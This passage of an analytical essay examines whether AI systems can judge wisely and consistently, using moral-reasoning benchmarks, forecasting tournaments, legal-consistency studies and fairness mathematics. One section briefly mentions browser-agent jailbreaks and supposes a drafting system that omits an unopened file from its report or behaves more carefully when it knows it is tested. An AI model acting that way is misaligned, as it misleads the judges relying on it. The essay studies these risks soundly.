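On the published cases, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer to the public's about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models also did better than the public on this task, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any task. On the new cases, no model was significantly better than the public at picking out relevant features, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, which means raters would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. But the models were about as good as the public at explaining why the features mattered and reaching a conclusion.

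This result fits the view that models reason competently about the considerations they identify but don't always identify the right ones. The experiment can't quite establish this, because the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways. For example, the models could not have seen the new cases in training. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer, and they didn't control for style.

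Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases. They may be no better at noticing what matters, or they may be better at it in ways that raters without philosophical training don't recognise. The same doubt applies to the models' scores, since this test of reasoning also depends on which answers people prefer.

Newer models may do better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of eight models on cases with and without irrelevant material. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the features stayed very similar. A much smaller model did markedly worse, so the test can detect failure. However, it measures stability, so a model that overlooked a relevant feature in both versions of a case would still do well.

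Researchers who write such a test have to decide for themselves which details are irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges that moral irrelevance is highly subjective and depends on context, so it cannot guarantee that its distractors are irrelevant for every purpose. A tenant's hair colour has no bearing on the rent, but it would matter if the landlord tended to evict people with red hair.

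A wise adviser also knows when to ask for more information. Only three of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested this. In most of the others, the model had to answer a fixed case in one turn, so it could not ask for missing facts, such as why a tenant had left.

### Grading the reasons

Another approach is to have experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, with at least 20 per case, each weighted by importance. The criteria assess whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they interact, and helps the person see their options. Two people with different moral views can both do well, so this approach suits questions on which reasonable people disagree.

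Experts are expensive and have blind spots, so *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) used 13 models to write criteria of this kind for 500 dilemmas, with weights from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Suppose a rubric for the lease dispute gives three points for noticing that the landlord found a new tenant, two for asking why the first tenant left, and minus three for inventing a clause in the lease. An answer that mentions 30 considerations will probably earn most of the points, including those for trivial ones. Swartwood makes a similar complaint about psychologists' wisdom tests, that listing what could matter is much easier than seeing what does matter in a particular case.

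The reasons a model gives may also have played no part in its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues ask whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's proposed stages of human moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. A child's progress through the stages may reveal something about how the child thinks, but a model trained on Kohlberg's work can write in the style of the last stage without having progressed through the earlier ones.

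Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that investigated whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. Researchers could do this by building on Semler's condition that a decision should change when the relevant facts change. They can remove a fact that the model cites and see whether its verdict changes. They can also reword the question and see whether the verdict stays the same.

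Models have done badly on the second kind of check. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which language models favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should the tenant pay?" and to "Should the landlord let the tenant off?", and fluently justify both answers, though at least one justification would have to be a rationalisation.

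Snoswell and colleagues think that in most cases researchers should test whether a model is reasonable rather than look for a correct verdict. They call an agent reasonable if it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases consistently, and makes only understandable mistakes. Researchers can test much of this without an answer key, and it is a sensible standard for a system that has to serve people who disagree. But someone has to set the acceptable range. In slaveholding Charleston, respectable people would have set a range that included slavery and excluded abolition, and a planter could have defended slavery consistently all his life. A test of reasonableness can expose a careless or erratic judge, but it isn't designed to identify one whose moral judgement is better than everyone else's.

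### Judgement that events can check

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, and a pleasant writing style doesn't raise the score. The questions are often messy, such as whether a government will fall by September, and a good forecaster has to weigh conflicting evidence and know how uncertain to be. Most accounts of wisdom include these skills.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between their scores is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one team gave it 80 per cent and the other 60 per cent, the first is ahead by 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points.

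In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by an average of 20 points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 61 per cent and giving it 50 per cent. The bots had made no clear progress in a year. By spring 2026, in a tournament that Metaculus ran with 173 bots, the gap had nearly disappeared. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points, roughly the difference between 50.1 and 50 per cent. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes this as a statistical tie.

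Other results are similar. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores there come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which both teams forecast the same questions in the same period.

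These results challenge the claim that AI cannot exercise judgement under uncertainty. One possible explanation is that forecasting needs less judgement than it seemed to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. A bot can do that analysis. To answer one question, a bot read Amharic election results from the Ethiopian election board's files. Developers can also test a bot on past events as if they had not happened yet, adjust it, and try again. They could improve a machine judge this way only if they already knew which of its past verdicts were just.

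Judges also tend to need conditional forecasts, such as whether a tenant will pay if the judge allows payment by instalments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to expected AI systems to improve gradually at these questions. They would not guess how the systems now compare with an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

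If AI systems become excellent at conditional forecasts too, they will be able to help judges avoid many bad decisions by predicting what each order would lead to. But a judge would still have to decide whether it is worse for the landlord to lose €3,000 or for the tenant to lose her home, and a record of accurate forecasts is no evidence that a system would weigh those losses well.

### Unfamiliar problems

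Critics of AI have often said that it fails in unfamiliar settings because it only recombines what it has seen in training. This would be a serious defect in a judge, since unusual cases most need judgement. In early 2026 the critics had good evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

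By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version of the test, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It is therefore no longer true in general that AI fails at unfamiliar problems, and anyone who argues from such failures that machines can't be wise needs a narrower premise.

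Epoch AI, a research group, tested how well models learn by having them play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. There was no sign that they were better than the older models at learning as they played. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so this may have changed.

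Another possibility is that moral novelty is a different problem. A player in an unfamiliar game can try something, see what happens, and find out whether the level is complete. When Viktor overlooked the brother, both parties signed happily and he got no sign that he had made a mistake. The lease and the debt were ordinary, but the dispute also involved a person whose interests nobody had mentioned, and that was the new element. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can work out an unknown goal from feedback, but much weaker evidence that it would notice someone like the brother.

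### Good answers and good conduct

In almost all of the moral tests, a model answers a question about what someone should do. Only two of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed put models in interactive situations where they had to act. This gap is significant because Snoswell and colleagues think that language models understand morality far better than they behave. The work they cite includes *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024), which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation did not reliably refuse them when operating a web browser.

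People also give better advice than they follow. The depressed man whom Whitcomb would consult knew how to live but didn't live that way. If a system only advises a judge, its conduct is mostly its answers, so testing those answers covers most of what matters. A system that drafts awards also decides which letters to read closely, whether to mention that two dates conflict, and whether to report that it couldn't open a file. If asked, it might correctly explain why an honest clerk would report the unopened file, and then draft the award without reporting it.

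Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on the unfiltered material that working systems handle, including records of the systems' own actions. For a machine judge, this could mean giving it 200 complete case files and asking only for draft awards. One file would contain the letter about the brother, another would have a page missing, and in a third the landlord's figures would not add up. Researchers could then count how often the drafts dealt with these problems, and give human judges the same files and the same amount of time. The system must not be able to tell the planted files from ordinary work, because it might be more careful if it knew it was being tested.

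## Treating like cases alike

Two tenants who signed the same lease, left on the same date and left for the same reason should owe the same rent. If one has to pay €2,000 and the other €5,000, at least one amount is wrong, even if we don't know what the right amount is. Consistency is therefore one of the few parts of justice that researchers can measure without knowing the correct decisions. People also often claim it as an advantage of machines, since a program doesn't get tired or take a dislike to anyone.

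### Consistency, impartiality and accuracy

A judge is consistent if cases that are alike in every relevant way get the same result. A judge is impartial if the result doesn't depend on who the parties are or on the judge's own interests, and accurate if the result is right on the facts and the law. A judge can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

Suppose the correct award in the lease dispute is €2,000. Judge Albers owns several flats and always gives landlords everything they ask for, which here is €5,000. He is consistent, but neither impartial nor accurate.

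Judge Brandt tosses a coin and awards €5,000 for heads and nothing for tails. She is impartial, since both sides have the same chance, but she will treat tenants with identical cases differently, and neither figure is right. In a real case, Virginia judge James Shull settled a child custody question with a coin toss, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*).

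Judge Conti favours her friends. Today's tenant is a friend, so she looks for a reason to reduce the claim, finds the law that limits it, and orders the tenant to pay €2,000. Her verdict is accurate, but next week she will order a stranger in the same position to pay €5,000.

Conti can favour her friends and still be accurate only as long as they happen to be in the right. If every case has one right answer, a judge who always finds it will also treat like cases alike, so when two verdicts on the same facts differ, at least one is wrong. But a judge can treat like cases alike and still decide them wrongly, as Albers shows, so two identical verdicts may both be wrong.

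Some differences between rulings are harmless or even desirable. The law may allow any award between €1,900 and €2,100. A judge may also have a good reason to depart from a rule, in which case the two disputes differed in a relevant way.

### How much human judges differ

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. They discuss a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously agreed to impose a prison term in only three cases. The average sentence was about seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would typically have differed by more than three and a half years.

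Some judges were harsher than others overall, which the book calls level noise. There was about as much pattern noise, where judges react differently to particular kinds of case. For example, one judge may be severe with fraud and lenient with theft, while a colleague does the opposite. Comparing the two judges' average sentences would not reveal this.

The cases in that study were short written descriptions, and judges might differ less after a real hearing. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 real cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. In each case, a magistrate decided whether to release someone on a personal bond or require cash bail.

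For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the researchers found a series of at most five yes-or-no questions, about matters such as age and earlier warrants, that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions they analysed. The questions differed between magistrates, and those for two of them gave opposite results in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time.

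Some of this variation is not noise, because cases that look alike in a database may be very different in the courtroom. In about 18 per cent of cases, none of the good simple formulas predicted the decision. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases and found that every one involved an error on a form, an offence in another county, or a detail missing from the database. For instance, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but the one who had beaten his wife and their three-month-old child did not get a personal bond, and the other did.

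Missing details should affect comparisons within one magistrate's cases about as much as comparisons between magistrates, so they don't easily explain the gap between 76 and 55 per cent. But the 76 per cent may be too high, because the researchers had already removed the decisions their formulas couldn't predict.

### The parole study

The most famous evidence of judicial inconsistency is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Prisoners succeeded about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the judges had stopped to eat. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

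Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison's group, prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Because such prisoners succeed less often, success rates would fall before a break even if the judges were never hungry. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the decline remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer.

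Andreas Glöckner pointed out another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, and refusals about five. If a judge has six minutes left and avoids starting a case that looks long, the last case before the break will usually be a refusal. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the apparent decline.

Hunger may still have had some effect, but the parole study can't show that it was nearly as large as the raw figures suggest, so the study is poor support for replacing judges with machines. The evidence that judges differ from one another is much stronger and doesn't depend on that study.

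### Models that change their minds

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, then asked three leading models of the time which side should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

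The 43 per cent of cases counted as unstable may include some in which GPT-4o nearly always gave the same answer, because a single stray answer in 20 was enough. A model that favours one side 95 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of giving at least one stray answer in 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). The researchers had also chosen cases that divided human judges.

The instability would still be hard for a litigant to detect. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. A tenant who received one of these answers would see a competent judgment and could not tell that another run would have reached the opposite result.

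Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, reworded each of five legal questions 2,000 times and found that the models' answers varied with the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that these results are hard to interpret because Choi's two measures of the models' confidence sharply disagreed.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, used more cases and controlled the wording more tightly. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording each question nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both verdicts at least once. Some wordings might confuse a person too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered. But models also changed their answers when "yes or no" became "no or yes". GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in at least eight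 of the nine wordings for only about half of the disputes.

Chance can affect an answer through details that nobody would think important. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Stein et al., 2026) returned to the trampoline case, in which an AI model's answer to the judge had been that the installation was "landscaping". GPT-3.5 gave the opposite answer when Stein et al. put the judge's questions to it. The model had first written a definition of landscaping, and its wording influenced the next answer. If the definition happened to contain the words "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers fell by about 30 per cent.

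In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed 79 per cent of the time. A litigant's result would therefore also sometimes depend on which company's model the court used, much as it now depends on which judge is sitting.

An AI judge's decision might also depend on who wrote the arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models argue both sides of 15 appeals that had divided real courts. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if the arguments made no difference, each advocate would have won about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the weakest, the figure ranged from 63 to over 90 per cent.

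A good judge should respond to good arguments, so some of this influence is proper. But it means two tenants with the same case could get different results because one had a better lawyer. The experiment included no human judges, who might be just as easily swayed. Suttle and Lillis add that a model may look hard to persuade only because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

### How far developers can fix this

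Most of the models in these legal experiments are now old. Later tests cover newer models, but in most of them the model chooses the better of two AI-written answers, which is easier to set up than having it decide a lawsuit.

In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models made each of 29 such choices 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's choices differed from its majority choice. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority choice in a quarter of the cases tested. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 models 880 items, each in two wordings. On all four kinds of task, models agreed with themselves less often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same, so the changes weren't only random variation.

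Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. A rigid scoring method may reject a correct answer because it uses a synonym. This is a good objection to many tests, but it is weaker when a model has to name the winner of a dispute, because "the landlord" and "the tenant" are not synonyms.

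One remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer. Yagubyan found that it took 11 attempts, on average, to match the majority answer from all 50 attempts with 95 per cent probability. Asking 11 times would cost a court little money. But it would not help much if the wording of the question had pushed all 11 answers in the same direction, so the court would need to vary the wording too.

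Developers can also build models specifically to make choices. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five such models by sending each one the same 50 questions twice. Four models made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96 per cent of them. This suggests that developers can largely prevent random variation in responses to identical requests.

### A consistent machine can still be unjust

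Some people think that solving inconsistency would settle the matter. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, argue that a judge's highest aim in any legal system is consistency that people can amend. They report that their product, Arbitrus, was perfectly consistent when they reworded its questions, which they consider the defining test of a judge.

Judge Albers would pass that test. So would some of the worst models that Purushothama and colleagues examined, at least when the question kept the same form. They call these models stopped clocks. One version of Meta's Llama model said "not covered" in all 138 insurance disputes. It treated like cases alike only because it gave every case the same answer, and such consistency is worth little unless the judge also distinguishes between cases that differ. In 84 of the disputes, most of the people surveyed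 thought the policy covered the loss, so by their standard the model would have wronged 84 policyholders.

A model can also be consistent because it follows something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Stein et al. asked GPT-3.5 whether a prenuptial agreement referred to the first or the second divorce petition. The model gave option A a probability of 91 per cent whether A was "first" or "second". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two of the models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave highly repeatable verdicts while strongly favouring answers in one position. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such preference, so developers can avoid this fault. But a court would not detect it by checking only whether a model repeats its verdicts.

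The specialised models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* also made mistakes. On one set of 270 questions, four of them chose the correct answer between 73 and 80 per cent of the time. Asking one of these models the same question again would usually produce the same mistake.

A standard formula in statistics shows how a consistent judge can do more damage than a noisy court:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

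Bias here is how far the average award is from the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the awards. Suppose that the right award is €2,000 and that three judges award €1,000, €2,000 and €3,000. Their bias is zero, and their average squared error is about 667,000. A machine that always awards €3,000 has no noise, but its squared error is 1,000,000. If it always awarded €2,500, its squared error would be 250,000, and it would be better than the judges by this measure even though it never gave the right award.

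A consistent mistake is easier to correct than inconsistent ones, and this is probably the best part of Kieffaber et al.'s argument. If a machine overcharges every tenant by €500, somebody who notices can fix it for all of them at once, whereas no single correction would fix three judges who err in different directions. But somebody has to notice first. The losing side has an obvious ground for appeal when two judges disagree about the same legal point, but tenants who all get the same wrong answer from a machine have no conflicting decision to cite.

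Using several models may not help, because they can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases in which a specialised model was confident and wrong. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96 per cent), compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent.

Models may also agree where people reasonably differ. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners and 26 language models graded the same bar-exam answers. The examiners split two to one on a point the grading rules left open, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the models followed the majority or came close to it, and none consistently took the minority's side. If the minority was right, replacing the examiners with models would have hidden the better reading.

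### When better predictions carry more bias

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested the impartiality of 16 models on Chinese criminal cases. They altered details that should make no difference, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court had broadcast the trial online, and asked each model for a sentence. In the main test, the sentence changed more than 15 per cent of the time on average, and 14 of 15 models showed systematic bias.

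The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to be more biased. This makes sense if the real sentences were biased too, because the study measured accuracy by agreement with human judges, and a model could become more accurate by learning their prejudices. For example, when a model's sentence depended on whether a defendant had a rural or an urban household registration, it tended to be harsher for the rural defendant, and earlier research had found the same in Chinese courts.

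Less consistent models showed fewer significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias. If Judge Albers gave landlords too much on average but his awards varied wildly, for example, his bias would be hard to detect. Making an inconsistent model more consistent could therefore expose a prejudice it already had. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so none was close to usable as a judge.

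### Why measures of fairness conflict

A defendant's household registration should not affect the sentence at all. Treating like cases alike is harder when a judge has to predict something, such as reoffending, that is more common in one group than another.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the commercial risk score from the *Loomis* case, in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants and about 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both claims were broadly correct.

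Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that such conflicts are generally unavoidable. Chouldechova's version uses this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms apply to one group at a time, and "flagged" means rated as high risk:

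- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but are flagged anyway.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people each. Half of group A will reoffend and a fifth of group B will. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people a risk score flags will reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the score misses 40 per cent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

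| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Innocent people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| All innocent people | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Among people who will not reoffend, a member of group A is four times as likely as a member of group B to be flagged.

We could make the false positive rate 10 per cent in both groups, but then we could not keep both the accuracy of a flag and the share of reoffenders caught equal across the groups. If a flag still has to be right 60 per cent of the time, the score can flag only 5 innocent people and 7.5 reoffenders per 100 members of group A, so it will miss 85 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If the score still has to catch 60 per cent of reoffenders, it will flag 30 reoffenders and 5 innocent people per 100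 members of group A. A flag will then be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent of the time in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. A score of 70 per cent, for example, should mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending in both groups. The average score for reoffenders should be the same in both groups, as should the average score for people who don't reoffend. Scores can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

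### Why judges face the same conflict

Chouldechova's equation applies to human judges as well as to software. If a judge keeps 50 members of group A in jail and 20 members of group B, we can count who would have reoffended and fill in the same table. The equation holds whether she used a formula or her intuition, and whether or not she knew which group anyone belonged to. If she overrides a risk score, the numbers in the table may change, but they will still satisfy the equation.

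Better judgement reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 90 per cent of the people a judge detains would have reoffended and she misses only 10 per cent of reoffenders, the false positive rates fall to 10 per cent in group A and 2.5 per cent in group B. Far fewer innocent people are in jail, but those in group A are still four times as likely to be there. As long as PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates.

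The base rates may be wrong, since researchers usually count arrests or convictions rather than crimes. If half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group A and only two in five in group B, the records will show rates of 50 and 20 per cent. The first remedy in that case is better data, but it won't make the rates equal for every pair of groups. Young men, for example, commit more violent crime than old women, and few people think policing alone explains the difference.

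Some philosophers argue that not all of these measures are about fairness. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that a perfectly fair procedure can produce unequal error rates. In a simplified version of his example, everyone in one room has a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and everyone in another has a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The best prediction is heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. This prediction is wrong about everyone in the first room whose coin lands tails and about no one in the second room whose coin does, but it hasn't treated anyone unfairly.

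The example shows that unequal false positive rates don't prove a judge is prejudiced, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore those rates. Nobody goes to jail because of a wrong prediction about a coin, and a coin's bias doesn't depend on how a society has treated its owner. If innocent members of one group lose their jobs and homes four times as often while awaiting trial, they suffer most of the harm from a policy that protects everyone, and they can reasonably ask for a different policy even if no judge has wronged them.

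Someone who claims that a machine is more just than a judge therefore has to say which measure they mean. A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate, and a future victim about the false negative rate. An official acting on a flag needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. A machine might do better than a judge on one of these measures and worse on another.

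Whether a court measures the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio can matter even when a machine makes fewer mistakes in both groups. Suppose a judge wrongly detains 50 per cent of innocent people in group A and 15 per cent in group B, and a machine would reduce these figures to 40 and 10 per cent without missing any more reoffenders. The difference would shrink from 35 to 30 percentage points, but innocent people in group A would be 4 times as likely to be detained as those in group B, up from 3.3 times. It would be strange to keep the judge for the sake of that ratio, since the machine would detain fewer innocent people in both groups, but a court that had promised to reduce the ratio would have to explain why it had broken its promise.

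## Following the law and departing from it

A judge who applies one rule to everybody treats like cases alike, but the rule may work badly in a case its writers didn't foresee. Suppose a statute lets tenants end a lease only by registered letter. A flood has closed the post office, so a tenant carries her letter to the landlord, who reads it and signs a receipt. He later sues for more rent because no registered letter came, and he should win according to the words of the statute.

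In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that laws have to be general, but that on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that they will get some unusual ones wrong. In those cases, Aristotle thinks it right to correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. He calls this equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gives the example of a man who hits somebody while wearing a ring. A law against wounding people with iron would cover him if read literally, but under equity he would not count as an armed attacker.

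The lawmaker who required a registered letter presumably wanted proof that the landlord had received notice, and the signed receipt provides it. A judge who accepts the letter is therefore serving the purpose of the law. But a judge who let every tenant leave after one month, thinking three months' notice too long for anybody, would be overriding the lawmaker's decision, because the lawmaker chose three months with ordinary tenants in mind.

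For the same reason, equity is little help against a wicked law whose makers knew what it would do. The Congress that passed the fugitive slave law of 1793 foresaw that judges would use it to send people back to slavery, so a judge who refused to apply it would have needed a justification other than equity. Mercy is different again, because it spares someone the law rightly condemns, and it raises the question of who may grant it.

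The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman contrast equitable justice, in which judges use discretion in individual proceedings, with codified justice, which routinely applies standard procedures to a set of facts. According to a review in Jotwell, they think law and technology change together, rather than law only responding to new inventions. If they are right, courts that adopt machines suited to codified justice may come to expect less equity from human judges too.

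### A war-crimes appeal

A formalist judge decides by the legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or the result. The legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that in practice judges also respond to many other things, including their sense of what is fair. Aristotle's equitable judge doesn't exactly fit either description, because she sometimes departs from the rule, but only for a reason connected with its purpose.

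Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested what influences judges' decisions. They gave US federal judges a slightly altered appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, with briefs focused on one easily understood question of law. In the four versions of the case, the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw one version and had 55 minutes to decide it.

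The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the lower court's decision at a rate 45 percentage points higher for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

The sample was small, with 32 judges in Spamann and Klöhn's count and 31 in a later one. If 16 judges considered each defendant, a 45-point gap is about seven judges. If 14 of 16 upheld the decision against one defendant and 7 of 16 upheld it against the other, for example, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. The defendant therefore probably did affect the rulings, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding about precedent is less secure, because an experiment with groups this small would usually fail to detect a real effect of 20 points.

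Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of what happened with the judges. Law students in the same experiment had responded much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, with little success, and concluded that "Judge AI" is a formalist.

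Posner and Saran say that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. They don't assume that this made it a better judge, since most people would agree that the students it resembled were not qualified for the job. There is also some doubt about whether the model was more accurate. The precedent was weak by design, and a good lawyer gives a weak precedent little weight, so the judges may have been right to discount it, and GPT-4o may have given it too much weight.

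*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran's summary for a Columbia law blog, goes further and suggests that AI by its nature cannot replicate part of what human judges do. One experiment can't establish that, because the failure of some prompts is evidence about GPT-4o rather than about AI in general. Developers might well be able to train a model that sympathy could sway if they wanted one.

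### A road accident and two states' laws

In the other experiment, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case, a fictitious car-accident claim. The parties lived in one state and the accident happened in another, so each judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. That choice determined whether the damages were capped.

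In the story, some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. When both parties live in the same state, their shared home will usually count for more than the place of the accident, so the two courts should apply different laws to the same crash. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. This produced eight versions, each given to seven or eight judges.

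Judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Klerman and Spamann call this weak evidence at best that the law influenced the decisions or that rules constrain judges more than standards. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, although each judge had 50 minutes, almost as long as in the war-crimes experiment.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI*. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the paper, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was right under both the rule and the standard, and it didn't favour the sympathetic party.

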